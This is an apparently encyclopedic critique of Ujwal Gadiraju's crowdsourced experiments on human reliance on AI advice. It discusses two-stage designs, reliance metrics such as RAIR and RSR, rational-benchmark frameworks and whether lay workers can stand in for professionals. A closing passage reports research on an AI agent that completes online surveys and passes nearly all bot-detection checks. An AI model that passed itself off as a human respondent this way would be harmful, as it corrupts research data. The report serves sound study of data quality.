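# Criticisms and limits of Ujwal Gadiraju's crowdsourced studies of human-AI reliance

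## How Gadiraju's group tests reliance on AI

Ujwal Gadiraju, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, studies how people use advice from AI systems, especially when they should follow it rather than trust themselves. He called this a "Sisyphean task", meaning one that never ends, in the subtitle of his 2023 talk *The How, What, and Why of Effective Human-AI Decision Making*. He used the phrase with a question mark in another talk, *Effective Human-AI Decision-Making or Everyone*. He explained in 2023 that the task is hard because users have to judge each piece of advice, often without learning how well the system performs. A system's score on a test dataset is also a poor guide once the data differ from those in the test.

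Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong, though they dispute the exact definition. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A loan officer and a model that make mistakes on different applications could do better together than either does alone, but only if the officer can tell which of them is right on each application. In practice, a person working with an AI often does worse than the AI would alone, according to Gaole He's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which Gadiraju co-supervised.

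The group's evidence comes largely from online experiments with crowd workers, people whom researchers recruit and pay through a platform such as Prolific to do short tasks or take part in studies. They usually work on a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for a real decision. Whether the results hold for other people, tasks and settings is a question of external validity. Most published criticism on this point concerns a method used across the field, not Gadiraju's work specifically. His group has stated several of the limits itself.

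### One experiment from start to finish

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked whether people who overrate their own skill make poor use of AI advice. The question comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, because they also lack the skill to notice their errors. Gadiraju and others had already found this bias among crowd workers solving logical reasoning problems, so the team used such problems again. Laypeople can understand them without training, and they are hard enough that help is welcome.

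The questions came from ReClor, a public dataset of difficult reasoning problems. Each has a short paragraph, a question about it and four possible answers, one of them correct. In a pilot, ten Prolific workers answered 30 questions each. The researchers used the answers of the six workers who passed the attention checks to choose two batches of six questions with similar difficulty, and four more questions for a middle phase. Six people is a small sample for judging two batches equally hard, and He and colleagues concede that other participants may have found them unequal.

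Participants answered every question twice. They first read the paragraph and answered alone, then saw the same question with the AI's suggestion and could keep or change their answer. The first answer matters because a participant who agrees with the AI may have thought the same thing anyway. With both answers recorded, researchers can look at the cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's suggestion and see whether the participant switched to it.

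The team also set the AI's accuracy in advance. In each batch of six questions, its advice was right on four and wrong on two (about 67% accuracy), so every participant received both correct and incorrect advice.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups in a 2×2 design, with or without a tutorial and with or without explanations. The tutorial consisted of the four middle questions, two of which the AI got wrong. After each question, it showed participants the correct answer and, if they had missed it, a hand-written note on why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. Participants without the tutorial answered the same four questions but got no feedback. For the groups with explanations, the interface highlighted the five stretches of text that a language model had weighted most heavily. After each batch of six questions, all participants estimated how many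 they had got right. The researchers subtracted the actual score from this estimate to classify people as overestimating themselves, judging correctly or underestimating themselves.

The researchers used several safeguards to keep out people who were clicking through for the money. They put three attention checks inside the tasks, such as a line in the middle of a paragraph telling the reader to select answer B. They also describe four checks placed randomly across the stages of the study. The submit button on each task page stayed locked for 30 seconds, since trial runs suggested that an honest attempt takes at least a minute. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

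Before recruiting anyone, the team calculated that it needed 244 participants. It assumed a moderate effect (Cohen's *f* = 0.25, meaning that group averages vary about a quarter as much as individuals do within a group) and wanted an 80% chance of detecting it. Because the team had four hypotheses, it divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four, to 0.0125. It recruited 314 people, excluded 65 who failed at least one attention check, and kept 249.

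### What the experiment found

Participants got 56.9% of their final answers right over the two batches. They would have done better by copying the AI every time. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in about 45% of cases.

In the first batch, the 101 people who overestimated their scores used the AI least. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores correctly and 50% for those who underestimated them. Their final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for the accurate judges and 72% for the underestimators. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they ended up with the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for the accurate judges. Gadiraju and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own competence leads to under-reliance on AI.

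The gaps are large, but the same people also over-relied on the AI when it was wrong. If they had started with the right answer, they kept it only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for the underestimators. This figure is rough because it rests on at most two questions per person in each batch, but it suggests that these people were bad at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply stubborn.

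It is also unclear whether overestimation causes under-reliance or the reverse. Participants estimated their scores after the batch, and the researchers compared these estimates with scores that already included the AI's help. Suppose two people both guess that they got four out of six. If one took good advice and got four while the other ignored it and got two, only the second counts as an overestimator, although both had the same opinion of themselves. Here the under-reliance produced the overestimation. Asking participants about their self-confidence before showing any advice would have helped to separate the two explanations.

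The tutorial brought people's estimates closer to their scores. Among the 87 participants who had misjudged themselves in the first batch and then received the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The effect on their reliance depended on how they had misjudged themselves. In the table, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was initially wrong ended up right after correct advice, and relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was initially right stayed right after wrong advice.

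| Measure | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The overestimators improved on all three measures, but none of these gains met the corrected significance threshold of 0.0125. The underestimators got worse on all three, and each of these losses met the threshold. The statistical evidence is therefore stronger for harm to the underestimators, for whom the tutorial was not intended, than for benefit to the overestimators. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators may have learned that they were better than they thought and become overconfident, or that they may have seen the AI make mistakes and lost trust in it.

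Regression to the mean is another possible explanation for the changes in the table. A score out of six is noisy, and people who underestimate themselves are disproportionately people who have just scored high. On the next six questions, their scores will tend to fall towards the average with or without a tutorial, and the scores of people who have just scored low will tend to rise. Both columns of the table show this pattern. Regression to the mean could also account for some of the improvement in self-assessment, since the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. The natural control is people who misjudged themselves and then did the four middle questions without feedback. The experiment included such people, but the before-and-after tests cover only those who had the tutorial.

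A comparison of all four groups on the second batch found no significant effect of the tutorial, the explanations or the two combined. Gadiraju and his colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped some participants and harmed others, so the effects cancelled out. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the tutorial had little effect on anyone's reliance. The sample-size calculation does little to settle this, because it was for four groups of about 62 participants, while the evidence for opposite effects comes from 50 overestimators and 37 underestimators.

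The highlighted text made no measurable difference to reliance, and 57% of those who saw it rated it only slightly or very slightly helpful.

He and his colleagues also ask whether their findings transfer to other settings. They write that most laypeople can attempt a logic puzzle, while expertise and familiarity with the subject may matter more in practice. They respond that psychologists have found the Dunning-Kruger effect in many areas, including tests of humour and grammar. This is a good reason to expect that people elsewhere will overestimate themselves, but it gives much less support for the idea that doctors or loan officers who do so will also ignore a correct AI.

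### The same design, many times over

*Knowing About Knowing* is one chapter of Gaole He's dissertation, and most of its procedure recurs in the other chapters. The researchers usually draw up hypotheses, register the design publicly before collecting data, build an interface, run the study on Prolific with attention checks, and test the hypotheses statistically. Every study of a single-step decision uses the two-stage procedure. The analyses cover 2,304 valid participants, all from Prolific, at a cost of about £15,000 for some 1,500 hours of work. The tasks range from loan approval and fact-checking to skin cancer detection, which participants attempted without medical expertise.

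*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports two studies of loan decisions. In the first, with 281 people, stating that the AI was 75% accurate did not change reliance, with or without a comparison to something like the five-day weather forecast. In the second, with 248 people, such comparisons again failed to produce appropriate reliance. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. After an exercise in correcting the AI's explanations, participants switched to its answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. That drop was not statistically significant, but a drop in their accuracy was. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 306 people on loan decisions and found clear over-reliance whether the explanations came in a dashboard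 or a chat window. Over-reliance was greater when a large language model ran the chat.

The results differ across studies. Participants in the hotel-review study relied too little on the AI, and those in the study of dashboards and chat windows relied too much. Even the loan studies differ. The researchers worried about under-reliance after the earlier pair and over-reliance after the later one, although all of them recruited laypeople to judge short applicant profiles in two stages. How an interface presents advice seems to matter a good deal, perhaps as much as any general tendency to trust or distrust machines. If a new interface can change the main problem from under-reliance to over-reliance within one kind of task, it is hard to predict what a bank with trained staff and real applicants would see.

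In the closing chapter of the dissertation, He acknowledges as a general limitation that all of the empirical studies used crowdsourcing, so crowd workers' circumstances and online working environment may have biased the findings. The studies also all simulated the collaboration between people and AI, as most of the field does. Bonuses gave participants a reason to make an effort, but He acknowledges that "there can be some differences in practical human-AI collaboration" and leaves reducing them to future work.

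## What counts as appropriate reliance

Each question in a two-stage experiment yields a first answer, a piece of AI advice and a final answer. Researchers disagree about how to turn these into a measure of whether someone relied on the AI appropriately.

### The formulas

Gadiraju's group usually reports accuracy alongside five measures of reliance, which He and colleagues define in *Knowing About Knowing*. Two of the five, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), come from Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formal definitions.

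Suppose a person answers six multiple-choice questions, A to F. The AI is right on A, B, C and D and wrong on E and F. The person's first answers are right on A, B and E. After seeing the AI's advice, the person switches to its answer on C and changes nothing else. On F, the person and the AI chose different wrong options.

| Measure | What researchers count | Out of | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
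| Accuracy | Correct final answers | All questions | 4/6 |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's | All questions | 3/6 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer | Questions where the first answer differed from the AI's | 1/4 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers | Questions where the first answer differed from the AI's | 2/4 |
| RAIR | Correct final answers | Questions where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 1/2 |
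| RSR | Correct final answers | Questions where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 1/1 |

The person took the AI's advice only once, but the agreement fraction is 3/6 because the person and the AI already agreed on A and B. Question F counts toward the switch fraction but not toward RAIR or RSR, because neither the person nor the AI had the right answer.

The perfect RSR comes from a single decision, on question E. Each batch in *Knowing About Knowing* had only two AI errors, so a participant's RSR could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it was undefined for anyone whose initial answers to both questions were wrong. The standard deviations of RSR in the first batch ran from 0.43 to 0.47, close to the maximum possible for a score between 0 and 1, which implies that roughly nine in ten participants scored exactly 0 or 1. An individual's RSR is therefore barely informative, though an average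 over a large group can still be useful.

RAIR and RSR also need to be read together. Someone who always copies the AI gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches to the AI's answer gets the reverse. A change to the interface can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but lower RSR than no explanation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is, which neither formula includes.

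Merging everything into one score does not solve this, because anything that makes people follow an AI more will tend to raise the score if the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

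### Three views of the same decision

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three views of what researchers should measure. Ten studies take the "traditional" view, which compares only the person's final answer with the advice. Another ten take Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view, which also uses the person's first answer and is the basis for the RAIR and RSR measures. Gadiraju's group mainly uses this view. The other two take Cabitza and colleagues' "dominance" view, which is about whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

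The table applies the review's labels to the six questions above.

| Question | First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |
| C | Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| D | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
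| E | Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| F | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |

On question C, the person took good advice and corrected a mistake. This counts as a success under the first two views, but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. In the third view, over-reliance seems to mean that the AI changed the person's mind, whereas most researchers use the word for following wrong advice. A reader who compares rates of over-reliance across studies without checking the definitions could easily be misled.

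Question F shows a different problem, because its traditional label is over-reliance even though the person rejected the AI's answer. The review codes answers only as right or wrong. That works for yes-or-no tasks, where two wrong answers must be the same, but not for logic problems with four options, where they can differ.

### Judging a choice by its outcome

All of these labels depend on whether the advice was right, which the person could not know when deciding. Suppose someone gets 40% of questions right alone, has an AI that gets 67% right, and cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Switching to the AI's answer in a random half of disagreements raises the person's expected accuracy to about 53%, and always switching raises it to 67%. Always switching is the best available policy, but it gives an RSR of 0, which Gadiraju's group reads as a sign of over-reliance. Switching half the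 time gives about 0.5 on both RAIR and RSR, so the person looks better balanced but gets more questions wrong.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) call the usual approach outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better. Gadiraju and his colleagues were aware of the difficulty. They write in their introduction that people should rely on an AI when it is accurate, then add that "when it is more accurate than humans" may be more precise, but their formulas still use the outcome.

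The formulas have a reasonable defence. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The person in the example lacks that ability, and an RSR of 0 and a RAIR of 1 describe this accurately. It is a mistake to infer from these scores that the person chose badly or should trust the AI less.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat the final decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI, much like the switch fraction. Guo and Wu's team compare this person with an imaginary rational decision maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The appropriate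 reliance level is the rate at which this decision maker would follow the AI. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than that, and under-reliance means following it less often.

The framework then uses four scores to work out what a person's mistakes cost:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies: always using the person's first answer or always using the AI's.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the rational decision maker's score.
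- *M* is the score of a rational decision maker who has to follow the AI as often as the person did, but picks the best occasions for it.
- *B* is the score the person actually got.

Reliance loss, (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *R*₀), measures the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (*M* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀), measures the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

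In the six-question example, if we score with the right answers known, copying the AI throughout gives an *R*₀ of 4/6. A perfect chooser would switch on C and D and keep the first answer on E, for an *R* of 5/6. The person switched once and scored 4/6, which is the best possible score with a single switch, so *M* and *B* are both 4/6. Reliance loss is 1 because the person switched too rarely, and discrimination loss is 0 because they switched on a good question.

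A benchmark estimated with hindsight is too high, because no real decision maker has the answers in advance. Guo and colleagues describe this estimate as an upper bound. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, supported the same conclusions.

They applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, a task similar to the one in *Knowing About Knowing*. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis showed that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so help in spotting the AI's errors would have been more useful than advice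 to trust it less.

Another reanalysis looked at an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, a task that Gadiraju's group has also used. The AI was so much better at it than the participants that even the rational decision maker gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. Such an experiment can hardly show people and AI doing better together than the AI alone, however well people choose when to rely on the AI.

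Under Guo and colleagues' definition, a person who copies every AI answer can still be over-relying. If nothing in a case indicates whether the person or the AI is right, a rational decision maker would copy the AI too. In a logic puzzle, however, the text settles the answer and a perfect reasoner would catch the AI's errors, so copying everything is over-reliance. The standard depends on what can be inferred from the available information, which may be far more than a particular person can work out.

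Gadiraju has since worked on a study with its own rational standard. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 Prolific participants 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the condition. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label, which exposed two-thirds of the bad ones.

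Each correct decision earned 30 coins. The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time and so earn an average of 16.5 coins per decision. When six of the ten systems are bad and none are labeled, picking one at random earns 13.5 coins on average, so a rational participant decides alone. Labels let the participant rule out four of the bad systems. Picking at random from the remaining six earns 19.5 coins on average, so delegating becomes the better choice. This standard depends on what participants could know beforehand, so they aren't judged irrational for relying on a good system that happened to make a mistake.

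Participants delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Accuracy labels helped them pick better systems but hardly changed how often they delegated. A separate group of 30 participants had ten systems, nine of them bad, and enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of decisions, although the model predicts that anyone who doesn't expect to beat 90% accuracy would delegate all of them.

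This is good evidence of under-reliance, with two qualifications. The model assumes that people care only about expected earnings, but Erlei and colleagues suggest that some may want to stay in control, and giving up a few pence to do so is not obviously a mistake. Participants also chose a system before seeing its answer, so the study measures how people choose between systems. It cannot replace RAIR and RSR, which measure how people judge individual pieces of advice.

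A rational standard is also harder to apply when it requires knowing what people believe. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI was right and then estimated its future accuracy. On average, these estimates moved about half as far as a Bayesian model implied (a slope of 0.494). But 67.3% of them did not move, and the rest moved, on average, nearly as far as the model implied (a slope of 0.949). The overall average is therefore a poor description of most individual responses and doesn't show that everyone learns too cautiously. Biswas and his colleagues add that an unchanged estimate may reflect rounding rather than an unchanged belief.

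### When the person and the AI agree at first

RAIR and RSR leave out every question on which the person's first answer matches the AI's. Gadiraju and colleagues explain that such cases do not clearly show reliance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) supports them. Its participants ended up agreeing with the AI about 73% of the time, but those who had answered first switched in only about 35% of disagreements. Much of the agreement came from people already sharing the AI's view.

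But because of the exclusion, neither measure can detect one way that AI advice can do harm. If a loan officer is inclined to approve a bad loan and a model recommends approving it, the model's agreement may stop the officer from looking again. The measures also don't count in favor of an officer who reconsiders and rejects the loan.

It also means that researchers assess different people on different questions. A strong reasoner's RSR covers most of the questions the AI gets wrong, while a weak reasoner's covers only the few of these that they got right alone. Some of the difference in RSR between two groups may therefore come from the questions rather than from how the groups treat advice.

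The group's reports of overall accuracy partly make up for this, since accuracy covers every question. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) also examined the steps before the final decision. They asked 233 Prolific participants to judge ten claims, with AI advice that was right on seven. A language model had split each claim into three smaller facts. Two of the four participant groups checked these facts one at a time against Wikipedia passages before they saw the AI's answers. The researchers scored these checks on all ten claims, including those where the person and the AI agreed. One of the two groups also rated how useful each passage was, which gave a second score for the intermediate steps.

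Participants who scored in the top half on the smaller facts had a higher RAIR than the rest (0.59 vs. 0.41) and got more of the full claims right (70% vs. 58%), but their RSR was almost the same (0.56 vs. 0.55). Doing well on the smaller facts was thus associated with accepting good advice but not with resisting bad advice. Because participants checked these facts before seeing the AI's answers, the score may largely reflect skill at fact-checking. Skilled people would probably do better on the full claims whether or not working through the smaller facts improved their reliance.

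Working in steps did not help overall. The group that worked in steps without rating passages got 66% of claims right, while a control group that checked each claim as a whole got 71%. He and colleagues see a benefit when the AI's advice is wrong, but it was wrong on only three claims, and both groups got about 34% right on average across those three. The only group the stepwise group outperformed on them had checked whole claims and then seen the AI's steps, and it got about 24% right.

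### Whether answering first changes reliance

The switch fraction, RAIR, RSR and Guo and colleagues' framework all require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for this first answer, but many real systems show their advice immediately. If committing to an answer changes how people treat advice, asking for one first affects the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

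Spillner and colleagues tested this directly. They asked participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The simulated AI was right on 11 of the 15. Of the 298 people in the analysis, 152 saw the AI's prediction at once and 146 made their own prediction before seeing it. About half of each group also saw explanations.

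Spillner and her colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's advice significantly increased over-reliance, although earlier work had suggested that it would make people more careful with wrong advice. The odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer were about 1.6 times as high (a coefficient of 0.46 in a logistic model, *p* = .001). The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The result rests on four wrong predictions, so it could depend partly on the particular students they were about.

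Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, got a different result. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. One of the three experiments compared advice shown alongside the photographs with advice shown only after a first answer that contradicted the AI. People followed the delayed advice less. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but less confident when they accepted correct advice. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Kokje and her colleagues conclude from all their experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

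Spillner's participants always saw the AI's prediction, while those in the face-matching experiment saw it only when it contradicted their own answer, which may have made them defensive. The AI was also much more accurate in the face-matching experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, and found that answering first brought people's reliance closer to the appropriate level but made them slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow. Asking for a first answer evidently can change behaviour, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the task and on how the advice appears.

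He and colleagues defend the two-stage procedure by citing evidence that people tend to decide for themselves before considering a system's advice. Everyone in their experiment answered first, so the procedure cannot explain differences between their groups, though it could affect the size of those differences. In the student-support experiment, people who answered first reported more trust with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), while those who saw the advice at once reported less trust with explanations (3.09 against 3.25). Spillner and her colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind for over-reliance.

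The comparisons between interfaces by Gadiraju's group are therefore more reliable than its absolute figures, such as the 45% switch fraction in *Knowing About Knowing*. Adding a condition in which participants see the advice immediately would show how much the procedure matters in a given task. Researchers could not calculate RAIR or RSR for those participants, but they could compare their accuracy and how often they accepted wrong advice.

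## Crowd workers in place of real decision makers

The objection to crowd workers is that they lack a loan officer's or doctor's training, accountability for mistakes and habits from years of similar cases. If these affect how people use advice, results from crowd workers may not apply to professionals. A comparison between two interfaces could then be accurate for the people who took part but still mislead a bank or a hospital.

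As with the two-stage procedure, the objection casts doubt on absolute figures more than on comparisons between interfaces. Suppose crowd workers accept fewer wrong answers with one interface than with another. Even if doctors accepted far fewer with both, the finding would still hold for them unless expertise changes the effect of the interface. A critic of the group's comparisons therefore has to show that expertise changes this effect.

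Lai, Chen and colleagues raised this worry in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of more than 100 papers. They listed the expertise a task requires among four features that affect how far results generalise. They also pointed out that lay people can easily attempt artificial tasks, but the results may not carry over to real applications.

### How common the practice is

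Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Eleven of the 22 report this kind of limitation, and around 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The two studies without lay people or crowd workers were on medical diagnosis and leaf classification, and the review's summary lists only the medical participants as target users. The review covers only studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, so its counts do not describe all research on AI advice.

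Five of the 22 come from Gadiraju's group, and all five used crowd workers. The workers' tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews, solving logic problems, planning trips and, in two studies, approving loans. Only the loan studies used a task that professionals normally do.

The objection is much weaker when lay people are the real users. In his dissertation, He presents lay people as the group that most needs help, because AI now involves nearly everyone and most people understand little about it. A crowd worker is a reasonable stand-in for a traveller who plans a trip with an AI assistant.

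The samples may also differ from the general public. Of the 121 Prolific participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of reliance on AI advisors, 62% were women and 52% had at least a bachelor's degree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 66% of participants were men. Researchers can correct such imbalances by recruiting to quotas, but the participants would still be lay people rather than loan officers.

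### Lay people judging skin lesions

In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (2024), He, Balayn, Gadiraju and colleagues asked lay people to judge whether images of skin lesions showed malignant or benign growths. They chose the task partly because doctors need help with growing numbers of images and partly because lay people find the medical concepts hard. The first is a reason to study doctors, but the experiment tested only lay people.

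In a pilot, 17 crowd workers judged 14 images without help and got 59.2% right. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 (71.4%). The main study used the two-stage procedure and kept 280 Prolific participants in five groups. One group saw only the advice. The other four also saw which medical concepts lay behind it, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil:

- One group saw each concept with a label for the strength of the evidence.
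- Another read sentences about how strongly each concept pointed to a malignant or benign lesion.
- A third read the same sentences with everyday analogies, for instance that a beak is a definite sign of a bird.
- The last group read the sentences and could ask for an analogy.

None of the explanations improved accuracy, which averaged 63.3%. Participants would have done better by copying the AI. Most people who saw explanations (61.8%) rated them helpful to some extent. Among those who did not find them helpful, the most common reason was that they lacked the knowledge to interpret them (41.9%), and another 16.3% said they did not understand them. Gadiraju and his colleagues conclude that a lack of domain expertise makes such explanations harder to understand.

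The researchers built part of this gap into the task. They renamed concepts such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" to "type 1" and "type 2", because the usual names reveal the answer ("irregular" sounds worse) and they wanted to test whether participants would learn what the concepts meant. Participants could look up an example picture of each concept, but a dermatologist would hardly need one.

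The sentences without analogies helped most clearly, raising RAIR from 0.53 with advice alone to 0.70. This means people accepted more of the good advice that contradicted their own judgment. But dermatologists already know how strongly each concept points to cancer, so there is reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over to them. This objection is stronger than the general one that crowd workers are not doctors, because it is specific.

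One benign lesion shows how missing knowledge can affect the reliance measures. Only 4.3% of participants judged it correctly at first, yet on average they were more confident about it than about any other image. The AI correctly classified it as benign, and 36.8% of the final answers were right. The measures count the remaining mistakes as under-reliance. A dermatologist who recognised the lesion at once would not have needed the advice, and the case would not have counted towards RAIR.

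There is also weak evidence that expertise changes reliance. Participants who reported knowing more about skin cancer switched to the AI's answer less often (a correlation of −0.175). But 166 of the 280 reported no experience or expertise, and the average rating was 1.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between people who know nothing and people who know a little. It also does not show whether switching less helped them.

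### Retired police officers and lay people

A second study that Gadiraju co-authored included people with professional experience. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose a crime hotspot for a police patrol. The task had eight two-stage rounds of three minutes each, and participants read investigation notes before their first choice. To imitate accountability, the researchers told them that the (hypothetical) chief of an intelligence unit would review their choices.

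The experts were 12 officers, aged 65 to 70, who had retired from the Dutch police in the previous five years. Serving officers were hesitant to take part because of discussions about the EU's AI Act. The lay sample was 180 people from Prolific. Participants saw no explanation, a text explanation, a visual explanation or both.

No form of explanation built appropriate trust in either sample. On average, the officers chose the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds and the lay people in three. Officers who saw text and visuals together reported more trust than the others (61 versus 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but they did not make better decisions.

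Mehrotra and colleagues write that expertise did not change the role of explanations in building appropriate trust. Twelve officers are far too few to establish this. An even split would put three in each explanation group. By a rough calculation, groups that small would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference in an explanation's effect between officers and lay people only if that difference exceeded two standard deviations.

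The scoring also gave the officers little chance to use what they knew from police work. Nobody can prove which hotspot is the right one to patrol, so the researchers decided in advance when the AI and the notes would be correct. They made the AI right in four of the eight rounds and the notes right in five. Someone who always followed the notes would have scored five, which is better than the average in either sample.

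Lay users and police officers may have made their decisions differently, judging by their written comments. Mehrotra and colleagues report that 42% of lay users mainly followed the AI directly, while 75% of the officers took a more analytical approach. But that 75% is nine people, and the two percentages describe different behaviours. The officers were also much older, took part in Dutch rather than English, and scored higher on AI literacy (6.8 against 4.7). Any of these differences could explain the contrast as well as police experience does. The study therefore provides only slight evidence that crowd workers can't stand in for police officers, and none that they can.

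Some officers appreciated the AI's choice when it matched their own understanding. Similarly, some lay people trusted the AI more when it had picked the same hotspot as they had. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research from outside the group, by Selten and colleagues, in which police officers followed AI recommendations that fitted their professional intuition.

They also cite outside work, including a 2022 paper by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf on domain expertise, for the view that experts criticise explanations more rigorously and sometimes trust AI too little, while lay users are more prone to over-reliance. If that is right, crowd studies will tend to overstate how much professionals over-rely on AI and understate how much they under-rely on it. An explanation designed to make lay people more critical could then worsen experts' under-reliance.

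### Inattention and answers written by AI

Data quality is a separate problem from participants' lack of expertise, because a crowd worker who tries hard still has no medical training, and even a doctor can click through a study without reading it.

Careless answers mostly add noise, but a worker who pastes the questions into a chatbot distorts a two-stage experiment in a more specific way, because the first answer no longer shows what the person thinks. If the chatbot solves a logic problem and the study's own AI then gives wrong advice, the worker may keep the chatbot's right answer. RSR would then rise, and the researchers would count the worker's reliance on a different AI as self-reliance.

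Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of data quality checks. The checks included logic puzzles, instruction-following tests, and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose machines because machines can answer them and most people can't. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

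The experiment shows what an agent can do, not how many agents take part in studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate the problem and conflate different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that another analysis found chatbots were not yet doing so. Two Prolific employees co-wrote the analysis. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher not involved in the work, called it "rigorous" but thought that coordinated human fraud was part of a broader problem.

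There is good evidence of such fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found people buying and selling worker accounts for MTurk, Amazon's crowd work platform. Many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little or no English and wanted the payment.

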